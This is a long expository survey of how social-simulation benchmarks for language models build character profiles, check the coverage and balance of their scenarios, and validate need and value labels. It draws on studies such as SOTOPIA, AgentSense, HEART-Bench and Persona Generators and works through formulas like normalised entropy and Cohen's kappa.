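Each model receives the scenario and its own character's goal and full profile. It never receives the other character's goal, and the characters' relationship determines how much of the other character's profile it receives. The prompt includes everything except secrets for relatives, friends and romantic partners, only the name, occupation, pronouns and public information for acquaintances, and none of the profile for strangers.

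These rules matter because a partner's values can change the best strategy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Saying that texting during a call is rude may work best if the partner values conformity, while explaining that it hurts may work better if the partner is especially caring. Dana and Luis are old friends, so the model playing Dana would have access to the fact that Luis values loyalty and achievement. It could remind him that she helped when he needed it, or suggest a repayment plan that he could take pride in finishing. If they were only acquaintances, it would have to infer from the conversation which approach suits him.

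The relationship label therefore changes both how close the characters are and how much they know about each other. A model may do better with friends than with strangers because friends are more willing to cooperate, or because it has more useful information. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some pairs of strangers each other's profiles. Showing friends each other's profiles also makes them unusually well informed, since few people could list a friend's moral foundations and decision-making style.

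Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the attributes in a profile are often correlated, but they considered this beyond their paper's scope and relied on GPT-4's common sense. They therefore set no rule for how often benevolence should appear with power, for example, although these values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

### Profiles that fit a story

AgentSense uses similar attributes on a larger scale, with 859 profiles and 366 occupations. Its characters must also fit scenes taken from films and television. Mou and colleagues had GPT-4o write a profile of each original character, then judge whether the character's age, gender and occupation could change without affecting the story. GPT-4o then generated replacement characters within these constraints. For example, a daughter in a family scene usually must remain a daughter of about the same age.

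Because each scenario template has five casts, Mou and colleagues could also measure how much a model's results depend on which characters it plays. Their profile sensitivity index is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the five versions of a template, averaged over all templates. A low value means the model does about equally well with every cast. A high value is harder to interpret, because the casts differ in several attributes at once and the same model can score differently when it plays the same cast twice.

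### Five ways to write a trait

Designers also have to decide how to express a trait in the prompt. The table gives invented examples of Dana's high agreeableness in five formats that researchers have used:

| Format | Dana's agreeableness |
|---|---|
| Trait name | Personality traits: agreeableness. |
| Graded adjectives | You are very sympathetic, very unselfish and very kind. |
| Questionnaire scores | Your agreeableness score is 4.6 out of 5 (average: 3.7). Higher scores indicate a more trusting and cooperative person. |
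| Autobiographical memory | I was nine when Mia broke my kite. She was already crying, so I told her the string had been frayed anyway. I cried when I got home. |
| Changing need | Your need for belonging is 6 out of 10. It rises to 8 because Luis has stopped answering your messages. |

The last row is only approximate, because a need for belonging can rise and fall within a day and would often lead to different behaviour than a trait would.

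A trait name is the shortest format and the vaguest. SOTOPIA's list of traits has five names but no levels, so "extraversion" could describe someone who is mildly or extremely sociable. A missing trait is also ambiguous, because a character without the label "extraversion" might be shy or just average.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) used graded adjectives to give personalities to buyers and sellers, following an earlier negotiation study by Huang and Hadfi. The adjectives come from words that Lewis Goldberg statistically linked to the Big Five traits in 1992. For each trait, the researchers randomly chose a direction, high or low, and one of three strengths. They then drew three adjectives for that direction and added "a bit" for a weak trait or "very" for a strong one, leaving the adjectives unchanged for a moderate trait.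 There is no neutral setting, so every character leans high or low on all five traits.

This method gives researchers precise control over the instructions, but it can produce odd characters. One apartment buyer was described as "very contented", a marker of low neuroticism, and "very gloomy", a marker of low extraversion. One person might imagine a quiet pessimist who is at peace with life, but another could reasonably think the profile contradicts itself.

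To check their method, Takenami and colleagues measured how much weight one model, Qwen2.5, placed on each sentence of its input during 20 negotiations. In 67 of 70 buyer turns, the personality instruction was among the top 30% of sentences. They concluded that the method works, but the evidence is weak, because a model can give an instruction a lot of weight without acting on it as intended. In the main experiment, they found no significant correlation between the assigned traits and how strongly a high opening price affected the buyer. Studies of people have had mixed results on whether this correlation exists, so its absence here doesn't show whether the instructions worked.

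### Profiles taken from real people

In *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) based their characters on human participants. Their benchmark, FairMindSim, tests how models respond to unfairness. They gave 1,017 people questionnaires on autistic traits, emotional reactivity, depression and sensitivity to injustice, and recorded whether each person tended to favour themselves or others when dividing resources. Each agent then received one participant's age, gender, location and scores. Participant 157, for example, is a 22-year-old man from Guangdong province who scored 27 for sensitivity to injustice, against an average of 32.33.

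In the test, an agent watches one player divide 30 points with another. It can accept the division or spend between 1 and 9 of its own 10 points to take away everything the first player kept. The agent makes this choice in 60 rounds, with different divisions and costs.

Basing characters on real people avoids having to decide which attributes belong together, because each combination occurred in someone. The averages in the prompt also help show whether a score is high or low. They are labeled "societal" averages, but they match those of the 1,017 participants, who had a mean age of about 24 and mostly lived in China. The same scores might be unusual in a different way for a middle-aged Canadian.

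The scores can also be hard to combine into a coherent person. Participant 157's prompt says he has no clear preference between helping himself and helping others, then classifies his personality as prosocial because he made the generous choice all nine times. It also gives him a below-average sensitivity to injustice. From this description, it isn't obvious whether he would pay to punish a stranger for being selfish.

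The human participants punished the first player 35% of the time. The ten models ranged from 13% for Gemini 3 Pro to 83% for a version of Qwen3, with GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet within about two percentage points of the human rate. The models differed widely despite the detailed profiles. Lei and colleagues did not analyse whether agents with higher scores for sensitivity to injustice punished more often.

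### Eleven characters with a thousand memories each

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether a model can infer a character's personality from the character's experiences. It has two characters for each of the Big Five traits, one very high (0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1) and one very low (0.10), and an eleventh with 0.50 on every trait. Claude Opus 4.6 turned these numbers into descriptions and habits, which psychologists and neuroscientists reviewed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote 1,000 memories for each character, covering ages 6 to 50. Each memory includes physical sensations, dialogue, private thoughts and consequences, so that events show the character's personality.

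All the characters face the same 64 situations, eight for each of eight stages of life. Experts drafted the situations using DIAMONDS, a framework that describes situations by eight features: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. Three families of language models then proposed what each character would do, and the experts chose, edited or rewrote the answers. The experts discarded 31 of the 704 pairings of character and situation, leaving 673.

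Each pairing became a multiple-choice question, with the character's own response and three responses from other characters in the same situation. In a question about a local injustice, all four options involve filing the same complaint, so a model has to recognise the character's personal style. The very introverted game developer prepares the evidence and submits it alone in a few words, while the other characters recruit allies, moralise or assign blame.

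In the main test, the models did not receive the personality profiles. They got the character's occupation and, in most conditions, some relevant memories. These are the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of 16 models:

| Information about the character | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Occupation only | 25.9 |
| Occupation and memories | 64.9 |
| Occupation and written profile | 73.0 |
| Occupation, memories and written profile | 77.7 |

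Guessing would get 25% of answers right. On a subset of 150 questions, four psychology students given the same occupations and memories answered 80.8% correctly, compared with 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This suggests that the memories contain more information about personality than the model could use.

The direct profile worked better than the memories, but the comparison favours it because the experts used the same profile to decide which answers were correct. The test measures whether a model can recover the designers' idea of a character. It can't show what a real person with those memories would do, and Peng and colleagues suggest using observed human behaviour in future versions.

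They call the cast "trait-anchored", which is more accurate than calling the traits orthogonal (uncorrelated). Each character except the neutral one has one extreme trait, but the other four vary too. The very open character scores 0.35 for conscientiousness, while the least open scores 0.75. Across the eleven characters, openness and conscientiousness have a correlation of about −0.54. If a model does poorly with the least open character, it may be misreading low openness, fairly high conscientiousness or the combination.

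### Needs that change

All these formats describe a character who stays much the same. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, gave their agents needs that change over time. Needs such as hunger follow a simple rule:

N_t = min{ N_max, N_(t−1) + Inc_t − ΔN_(t−1) }

Here *N_t* is the strength of the need at time *t*, *Inc_t* is its natural increase, and *ΔN_(t−1)* is how much the agent's last action satisfied it. The need cannot exceed *N_max*. If Dana's hunger is 5 out of 10, rises by 2, and falls by 4 because she ate a sandwich, the new value is 3.

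Safety and belonging depend more on how a person interprets events, so a language model estimates how much each event changes them. Discovering that Luis has bought a new phone might raise Dana's need for safety by 2. The agent then considers several actions that could meet its most pressing need. It scores each one on how much it likes the action, how much other people would approve and how feasible it seems, then chooses the action with the highest weighted total. If all three factors count equally, Dana might give "press Luis for the money" scores of 3, 5 and 8, and "ask my sister for a loan" scores of 6, 7 and 4. The totals are 16 and 17, so she would ask her sister. If her sister had just refused another request, that option's feasibility score might fall to 1, and Dana would press Luis instead.

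Yan and colleagues report that removing the needs, planning or learning component increased errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.2. They tested the needs component on daily movement, using 159 seven-day movement records from Beijing. Hunger and tiredness explain a good deal about when people go home or visit a restaurant, but these results don't establish whether the same design makes a negotiation more realistic.

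### Stereotyped combinations

When a model fills in a profile, it may rely on stereotypes such as the caring nurse, the ambitious executive or the disorganised artist. Some of these associations exist in real populations, but a model can exaggerate them. If nearly every nurse in a benchmark is agreeable, researchers can't tell whether an agent is kind because of its trait label or its job. Stereotypes about gender or nationality would also make the characters less representative of the people they are meant to simulate.

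AgentSense's instructions may increase the risk of stereotyping. The prompt for profiling the original characters tells GPT-4o to fill in every attribute and "NEVER respond with 'Unknown'". GPT-4o must therefore assign moral values even to a waiter with three lines in a sitcom, based on little except his job, age and gender. Zhou and colleagues warn about stereotypes in GPT-4's scoring but do not discuss the same risk in the profiles it wrote.

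HEART-Bench deliberately gives characters jobs that match their traits. The highly conscientious character is a project manager, the extravert is a sales director, and the least open character sells building materials. Yet models that received only the occupation answered between 24.5% and 29.1% of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing, so the jobs alone revealed very little about the correct answers. This doesn't show that the characters are free of stereotypes, since the memories and correct answers could contain them too.

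Drawing traits at random avoids such associations but can produce people like the contented, gloomy buyer. Profiles from real participants avoid both problems but reproduce whatever is unusual about the sample. A designer who wants to keep using a model could generate the traits first, using correlations from human data, and have the model write only the name, occupation and history. The designer could then count the combinations of job and personality to check whether the model still gives certain jobs to certain personalities.

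### Values whose priority changes

A fixed value label has a different weakness. Dana may sincerely value benevolence and still put security first when her rent is due on Friday, while in June she might tell Luis to take his time. The label "benevolence" is accurate both times, but it doesn't specify how much of her own security she will give up for him. A list of several values has the same problem unless it also specifies which one takes priority and under what conditions.

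*Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?* (Biro, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether information about a person's needs helps language models resolve value conflicts. Biro generated 616 dilemmas by combining 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory with 11 social settings. Two small Gemma models predicted which of six actions a person would take, with or without a score from 1 to 5 for each of Maslow's needs. The scores changed some predictions, but their effects were modest overall, and the values in the dilemmas had more influence. Larger models might make better use of the scores. The scores stayed fixed during each dilemma, so the experiment tested the effect of additional context more than the effect of shifting priorities.

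Keeping a character's values fixed matters more in longer simulations. Zhou and colleagues deliberately limited SOTOPIA to short episodes with fixed goals, while recognising that real people's goals keep changing. Stable values are a reasonable simplification over 20 turns of bargaining about a chair. But over a simulated month, Dana would lose her flat, find another or get her money back, and it would seem odd if her priorities never changed.

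Changing priorities also make behaviour harder to score. If Dana starts the conversation patiently and ends it by threatening to tell their friends about the debt, a judge who has only her original profile may decide that the model has failed to stay in character. To tell whether her change of mind is believable, the judge would need a record of her needs at each turn, or at least a profile that describes what she does when she is desperate.

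## How can a benchmark's coverage and balance be checked?

Designers who say that a benchmark covers social life evenly are making claims about both its coverage and its balance. Coverage is how many of the categories, or combinations of categories, the benchmark contains. Balance is how evenly its scenarios or characters are spread over them. Anyone with a full list of labels can calculate both, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on the other.

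### Categories and combinations

A benchmark can include every category and still miss most of the combinations. Suppose 50 scenarios show friends who need belonging and another 50 show strangers who need safety. Both needs and both relationships appear equally often, but no scenario matches Dana and Luis's situation, in which someone who needs safety must get it from a friend. If a model does badly in the safety scenarios, researchers can't tell whether it has trouble with safety or with strangers.

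Software testers have a measure for this problem. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as

(combinations of *t* values that appear in the data) / (valid combinations of *t* values)

With *t* = 1, this counts single categories, such as safety. With *t* = 2, it counts pairs, such as safety between friends. If *t* equals the number of dimensions, it counts complete specifications.

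SocialArena's six dimensions originally had 2, 3, 5, 3, 5 and 2 options, which makes 900 complete specifications. Wang and colleagues report 600 because they dropped "a single individual" from the three options for the number of people, reasoning that someone alone can't have a social interaction.

The benchmark has 5,702 scenarios, or about 9.5 per combination. If each were drawn at random with equal chances, the probability of missing any particular combination would be about 0.00007, so all 600 would very likely appear. But these are the scenarios that survived filtering, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many survived in each category. Some filters, such as the one that requires emotional weight, apply to realistic scenes but not fictional ones, so they may have removed more of the realistic scenes. The figure of 600 therefore describes the sampling plan better than the finished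 benchmark.

SocialArena's options form 600 complete specifications but only 145 pairs, and 25 well-chosen scenarios would include every pair. At least 25 are needed because each scenario combines only one of the five needs with one of the five relational models. Those 25 scenarios would cover only 4% of the complete specifications, which might be acceptable to a designer who only wants to know that every need appears in every kind of relationship.

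SOTOPIA's characters are spread much more thinly. Choosing one label from each of its four schemes gives 5 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 1,000 possible combinations. If each character has one label per scheme, 40 characters can cover at most 4% of these combinations, and at most 40 of the 50 pairs of a trait and a Schwartz value.

The figure depends on how one counts, because SOTOPIA's profiles can list several traits or values. A character with two traits, two moral foundations, two Schwartz values and one style represents eight of the 1,000 combinations, so 40 such characters could cover up to 320. If each distinct list counts as a separate character, there are about 3.9 million possible characters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their characters are a small portion of those possible. A benchmark doesn't need millions of characters, but 40 are too few to show how, for example, agreeableness interacts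 with a concern for power.

### Measuring balance

A common measure of balance is normalised entropy. If *p_i* is the share of scenarios in category *i*, and the scheme has *k* categories, then

balance = −(p_1·ln p_1 + p_2·ln p_2 + … + p_k·ln p_k) / ln k

The result is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when every scenario is in the same category. An empty category adds nothing to the sum but still counts towards *k*.

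Suppose 100 scenarios are split 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 over Maslow's five needs. The entropy of this split is about 1.415, and dividing it by the maximum, ln 5 (about 1.609), gives a balance of 0.88. The largest category has eight times as many scenarios as the smallest, yet the score seems close to a perfect 1. A benchmark with 25 scenarios for each of four needs would score almost the same, 0.86, despite not testing the fifth need at all.

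Entropy also changes little when a category loses a moderate share of its scenarios. Suppose a designer samples the five needs equally, and the filters then reject half of the physiological scenes and a tenth of the others. Physiological scenes fall from 20% to about 12% of the total, but the balance score only falls from 1 to 0.99. The number of scenarios in the smallest category is therefore worth reporting too, because it affects how precisely a model's success rate in that category can be estimated. If a model succeeds about half the time, its success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 40 independent scenarios and 22 points with five.

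AgentSense, for example, classifies 54% of its scenarios as personal (homes and private gatherings), 37% as small society (schools, workplaces and communities) and 9% as large society (public spaces and online platforms), which gives a balance of about 0.83. It also reports that models achieved slightly more of their goals in the smaller settings, with an even smaller difference for the larger models. The imbalance therefore has little effect on the overall scores, but it makes the results for large society less precise.

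### How the mix can change the winner

Imbalance matters more when models have different strengths. In this invented example, model A is better in scenes about belonging, and model B is better in scenes about conflict:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on belonging | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Score on conflict | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average if 80% of scenarios concern belonging | **0.82** | 0.78 |
| Average if the split is even | 0.70 | **0.75** |

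The winner is different, although neither model's behaviour has changed. If *w* is the share of belonging scenes, A averages 0.50 + 0.40*w* and B averages 0.70 + 0.10*w*, so A scores higher whenever belonging scenes make up more than two thirds of the benchmark.

This also happens with real data. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right skill for an AI agent to use, which is not a social task. The data contain 774 queries of one type, 411 of another and 50 of a third. With the same predictions, one method came first when the largest type had zero weight, and another did when its weight was half or more. Leaving out each of the ten subgroups within the largest type in turn also sometimes changed which method came first. Researchers could run the same check on social benchmarks by leaving out one need or one type of relationship at a time.

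*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes the average score over the tasks a benchmark contains from a "target-standardized" score, which weights the tasks to match a stated population. If designers publish scores for each category, readers can calculate a target-standardized score with whatever weights they prefer. Reweighting can often correct poor balance after the test, but it can't correct poor coverage, because a category with no scenarios has no score to reweight.

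SocialArena offers the most direct evidence that the mix of contexts matters in social tests. Wang and colleagues ranked 15 models separately in contexts such as conflict, friendship, family and romance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For any two contexts, tau is the number of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so if 84 were in the same order and 21 in opposite orders, tau would be 0.6.

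Rankings can also differ by chance, particularly since each pair of models was compared only 50 to 80 times across the whole benchmark. To check for this, Wang and colleagues randomly split the data for each context in half and compared the two halves. In seven contexts, including conflict, friendship, family and interactions between strangers, the halves gave similar rankings, but these correlated only weakly with rankings from other contexts. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences, and a model that is good at comforting a friend may really be worse than its rivals at handling a dispute.

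Workplace, neighbour and business scenes were exceptions. Their rankings closely resembled the ranking for conflict, which Wang and colleagues attribute to many of these scenes also involving conflict. As with the friends and strangers, a model's low rank in workplace scenes may therefore be due to the conflict in them rather than the workplace setting.

These contexts differ from the six dimensions that Wang and colleagues sampled evenly. Equal numbers of scenes for each of Maslow's needs don't guarantee equal numbers of conflicts and friendly chats, and the results don't show whether rankings change from one need to another. The evidence supports balancing scenes across social contexts, but it doesn't yet show whether balancing them across needs is useful.

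### Choosing a target

An even split is only one possible aim. Designers have used three, and each suits a different question.

SocialArena is designed to have equal numbers in each category. *Resonant Minds* (2026) also describes a balanced selection of 90 scenarios from a set of more than 150 made for SOTOPIA, with 15 each for negotiation, exchange, competition, collaboration, accommodation and persuasion. Equal numbers make sense for finding a model's weaknesses because rare situations are tested as much as common ones.

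The overall average is harder to interpret, since hunger, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation don't take up equal parts of anyone's life. It also depends on how the designer divides the categories. Belonging gets 20% of the scenarios under an even split of Maslow's five needs, but if the designer divides it into friendship and family, the two together get 33%.

Another aim is to match how often situations occur in real life, which helps in estimating how well a model would do in everyday use. Mou and colleagues invoke this aim when they write that AgentSense has fewer higher-level goals, "reflecting real-life patterns". But scriptwriters choose scenes because they are funny or dramatic, so scripts such as *American Psycho* and *The Silence of the Lambs* are poor evidence of how often situations occur in life. A better source would be a study in which people recorded their conversations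 over several weeks. Even then, a situation can be rare but important. Most people rarely have to tell a friend that they may lose their home, but the friend's response matters a great deal.

The third aim is to match a particular group of people whom researchers have measured. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares 248 human conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four models. In each, a buyer and a seller argue about a basketball jersey that the buyer ordered for a sick nephew. The human participants had taken a Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers assigned each trait level to the agents about as often as it occurred among these participants. They described the traits with graded adjectives, as Takenami and colleagues did.

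Matching makes comparisons with people fairer. Humans walked away without a deal in 13% of the disputes, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and almost none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without matching, Gemini's higher rate could have come from playing less agreeable characters. However, Kwon and colleagues sampled the traits one at a time, which reproduces how common each level is but not necessarily how traits combine. If half of the participants were highly agreeable and half were very calm, independent sampling would make about a quarter of the agents both, but the true share among participants could be anywhere from none to half. The participants were also crowd workers playing roles, so they are a reasonable standard for this experiment but not for people in general.

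Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, tried to match a much larger group: a million people from 223 countries and regions who had answered a Big Five questionnaire. They began with some 160,000 short character descriptions that a language model had written from real people's blog and social media posts. A model then answered the questionnaire as each character. Hu and colleagues gave each character a weight:

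weight = (density of human answers near this character's answers) / (density of all characters' answers there)

A character whose answers are common among people but rare in the collection gets a high weight. Hu and colleagues kept the top 70%, then used optimal transport to decide how often to sample each character they kept, so that the whole set would resemble the human set.

They also tested six public collections of characters, all of which differed substantially from the human data. On one measure of distance, where 0 is a perfect match, a model with no character scored 0.37, and the public collections scored between 0.26 and 0.34. Adding many characters therefore helps, but not by much. A million answers are also not a random sample of humanity, since people who complete personality tests online differ from those who don't.

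### Generating characters to cover a trait space

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to cover the whole range of possible characters. They argue that matching a population is the wrong aim for stress tests, because unusual people cause many of the failures that such tests should find and a representative sample contains few of them.

They did this by improving the program that writes the characters:

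1. A language model writes a questionnaire for a particular context, usually with two or three dimensions along which people might differ.
2. The program creates 25 characters, first choosing where each should fall on those dimensions and then filling in the details.
3. Another model answers the questionnaire as each character, which places the character at a point in the space.
4. Six measures show how well the points fill the space, including the share of it that lies near a character, the size of the largest gap and the distance between the two most similar characters.
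5. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite code, changes the program and keeps versions that score better.

After 500 rounds, the best program covered 82% of the space on ten new questionnaires, compared with 44% to 73% for the alternatives. Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 characters from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, which had played no part in the training:

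| Source of characters | Human range covered (%) | Characters within the human range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9 | 98 |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Characters based on US demographic statistics | 51.5 | 100 |
| Characters with invented formative memories | 44.0 | 100 |
| Names only | 28.1 | 100 |

The last column shows why realism alone is a poor goal. When a model receives only names, its characters are all believable but rather alike. The evolved program produced a few characters outside the human range, but it covered more of that range and came closest to matching how common different personalities are. It still covered much less than a separate group of real people, who covered about 91%.

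The extra variety helped in a simulated test of a food delivery service, where the evolved characters raised problems that the standard ones missed, such as limited space in a shared fridge and older customers who needed to order by landline. The evolved characters found about 77% of the problems that any method found, compared with 62% for the characters with formative memories.

Paglieri and colleagues point out that a set of characters with full coverage can later be resampled to match any population, so the two aims are compatible. A designer could generate a wide range of characters, then use weights like those of Hu and colleagues to estimate results for a particular group. This works only if there are enough characters in each region of the trait space. Dividing each of the Big Five traits into low, medium and high already makes 243 combinations, more than twice the number of characters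 in the comparison above.

*DeepPersona* (2025) takes a related approach, building long profiles by working systematically through many human attributes. Its simulated populations came 31.7% closer to real answers on the World Values Survey. Both projects mainly measure variety through questionnaires, but characters who answer differently may still behave alike in conversation. Paglieri and colleagues looked at this in a car crash scene, where standard characters stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. The evolved characters reacted in more varied ways, including with open frustration.

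### Different labels, same story

An even count of labels can hide a lot of repetition. A benchmark might have 20 scenes for each of Maslow's needs, but if all 20 esteem scenes are about two colleagues who want the same promotion, it tests esteem in only one situation.

This is a realistic worry when language models write the scenes. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using five prompts. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara and the profession clockmaker. There was little difference between models, so switching to another would not have helped much.

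Generated stories repeat plots as well as words. *Echoes in AI* (2025) examines 100 continuations of the same story, in which the main character asks a policeman for directions. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. Someone who read only one continuation might think it original. The book keywords in SocialArena's prompts are meant to reduce such repetition, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much remained.

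Repetition also makes the results less certain than the number of scenes suggests. If a model's results on any two scenes in a category have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* scenes provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 scenes are worth about seven. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two.

Software can look for repetition by converting each scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring the distances between the lists. But Paglieri and colleagues warn that these distances can reflect differences in style rather than content. Two scenes about the same promotion may be far apart because one is set in a law firm and the other on a pirate ship. For a benchmark of a few hundred scenes, a person could read each category and group its scenes by the problem the characters have to resolve.

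## How do we know that a label is right?

A benchmark's coverage and balance figures can be trusted only as far as its labels are accurate. If half of its "esteem" scenes are about friendship, equal numbers of scenes for each need are weak evidence of balance. The usual check is to have several people label the same material and see how often they agree, although they may agree on a wrong label.

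### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who barely read the scenarios will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is equal to what chance would produce.

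Suppose two raters sort 100 scenarios into "relatedness" and "other needs". Each uses "relatedness" for 80 scenarios, and they give the same label to 80 of the 100. By chance, both would choose "relatedness" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "other needs" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It is this low because, although the raters agree on "relatedness" for 70 scenarios, they agree on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them put under "other needs".

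Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings. Some researchers prefer a version of kappa called PABAK, which ignores how common each label is. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), for example, uses it to compare agreement in large collections of tweets, news and Reddit comments labeled by moral foundation. With two labels, PABAK equals 2*p_o* − 1, so the same two raters would score 0.60. Readers need to know which coefficient a paper uses, and preferably how often the raters used each label.

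Percent agreement and alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, differ most when labels are rare. In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, pairs of annotators agreed 77% of the time on whether one of Maslow's needs applied to a line, but alpha was only about 0.30. For the narrower motives taken from Reiss, they agreed 91% of the time, with an alpha of 0.24. Much of that agreement was on motives that neither annotator had chosen. If two people each mark "saving" on 5% of lines and never on the same line, they still agree on the 90% of lines that neither marked.

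Rashkin and colleagues found that when annotators disagreed, they mostly confused motives within the same Maslow need, or motives with similar themes, such as rest and serenity. So although alpha is low for the sixteen or nineteen narrow motives, annotators may agree somewhat better about the general kind of need.

### What designers have checked

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe one of the more careful checks of value labels in *The Staircase of Ethics*. Their benchmark has 3,302 moral dilemmas that escalate over five steps. In one, a person who is short of money finds a wallet, and by the fourth step someone is threatening violence to get it. Three language models assigned a moral foundation and a Schwartz value to each possible action, and Wu and colleagues kept any label that at least two models chose. When all three differed, people chose the label.

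Twelve graduate students then reviewed the labels on 120 dilemmas, three per dilemma. They agreed with 80.3% of the moral-foundation labels and 83.5% of the Schwartz labels. But they only had to accept or reject a proposed label, which is easier than choosing one unaided.

One dilemma asks whether to give a sandwich to a hungry person on the street, and the proposed label for giving it away is "benevolence". Most people would probably accept that label. But the reviewers' instructions limit benevolence to the welfare of "close others" and put concern for all people under universalism, so a reviewer choosing from all ten values might well have picked universalism. Wu and colleagues don't describe mixing in deliberately wrong labels, which would have shown how readily the reviewers accepted a label.

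Wu and colleagues also required the two actions in a dilemma to have different labels. In a published example, two of the three models labeled an action "care", but the final label is "liberty", apparently because the other action had already received "care". In the same example, the three models each chose a different label for two of the ten actions. Wu and colleagues report only about forty such splits among the dataset's 33,020 actions, so either the example is unusual or the count is too low.

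Human checks of two other benchmarks, MotiveBench and AgentSense, found high agreement but did not cover the need labels. MotiveBench's annotators matched the set answers in 93% of cases, and AgentSense's checks of whether its goals were usable reached kappas of 0.79 and 0.61.

### Choosing a label unaided

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* how much the form of the question matters. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each Schwartz value, and had two people independently choose each text's main value from all ten, using a guide with definitions and examples. At least one annotator chose the benchmark's label for 95% of the texts, and individual choices matched it 78.1% of the time. But the two annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts (kappa = 0.58).

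These figures all come from the same 2,000 judgements, so a designer could truthfully report either that people support 95% of the labels or that two people agree on fewer than two thirds. The texts were also easier to label than average. Two language models had labeled 43,165 candidate texts and agreed on about a third, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept the highest-scoring texts from that third. People would probably agree less often on ordinary text.

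Several other studies collected independent labels. In *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators identified the needs behind characters' actions in picture stories. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people marked whether each Schwartz value was present in 240 texts written by a model. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares how people and five models labeled moral foundations in stories of everyday conflict. *MoralCLIP* (2025) includes human labels for images.

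| Source | Labels | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Maslow's needs | crowd workers | α about 0.30 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Reiss's motives | crowd workers | α 0.24 |
| Chung and colleagues | Maslow's needs (eight-level version) | trained annotators | κ 0.81 |
| Chung and colleagues | Reiss's desires | trained annotators | κ 0.75 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | one of ten Schwartz values | pairs of people | κ 0.58 |
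| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | each Schwartz value, present or absent | two people | κ 0.81 |
| *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* | care, authority, proportionality | pairs of people | κ 0.90, 0.66, 0.64 |
| *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* | care, authority, proportionality | five models | α 0.72, 0.59, 0.53 |
| *MoralCLIP* | moral foundations in images | three people per image | α 0.18 to 0.42 |

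The tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but the two studies of needs suggest that training helps a lot. Rashkin and colleagues' crowd workers completed a tutorial. Chung and colleagues' annotators were computer science students who learned the categories from a researcher with a psychology background and got detailed feedback on their first 100 examples. Chung and colleagues had also removed actions that didn't clearly express a motive.

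Care is consistently the easiest foundation to recognise. Fairness had the lowest agreement in images. The stories split fairness into proportionality, which was among the three foundations with the highest agreement, and equality, which was among the three with the lowest. People therefore recognise proportionality more reliably than equality, and Dana's "concern for fairness" could mean either.

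### Models as labelers

Language models now assign many of these labels, with accuracy that varies by task. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the same 1,000 texts to 20 models without definitions. On average, the models' first choice matched the benchmark's label 68.3% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 85.9%, compared with 78.1% for the human annotators. This comparison favours models somewhat, because models also produced the benchmark's labels. Chung and colleagues' picture stories were much harder. Across their four tasks, which allow several correct answers, no model found the exact set more than 39.2% of the time. The models they tested are about a year old.

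A model that recognises one value well may be poor at another. o4-mini did best on equality, but its agreement with people on purity was slightly below chance (κ = −0.05), while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.62. A designer who validates a model on care therefore can't assume that its purity labels are right.

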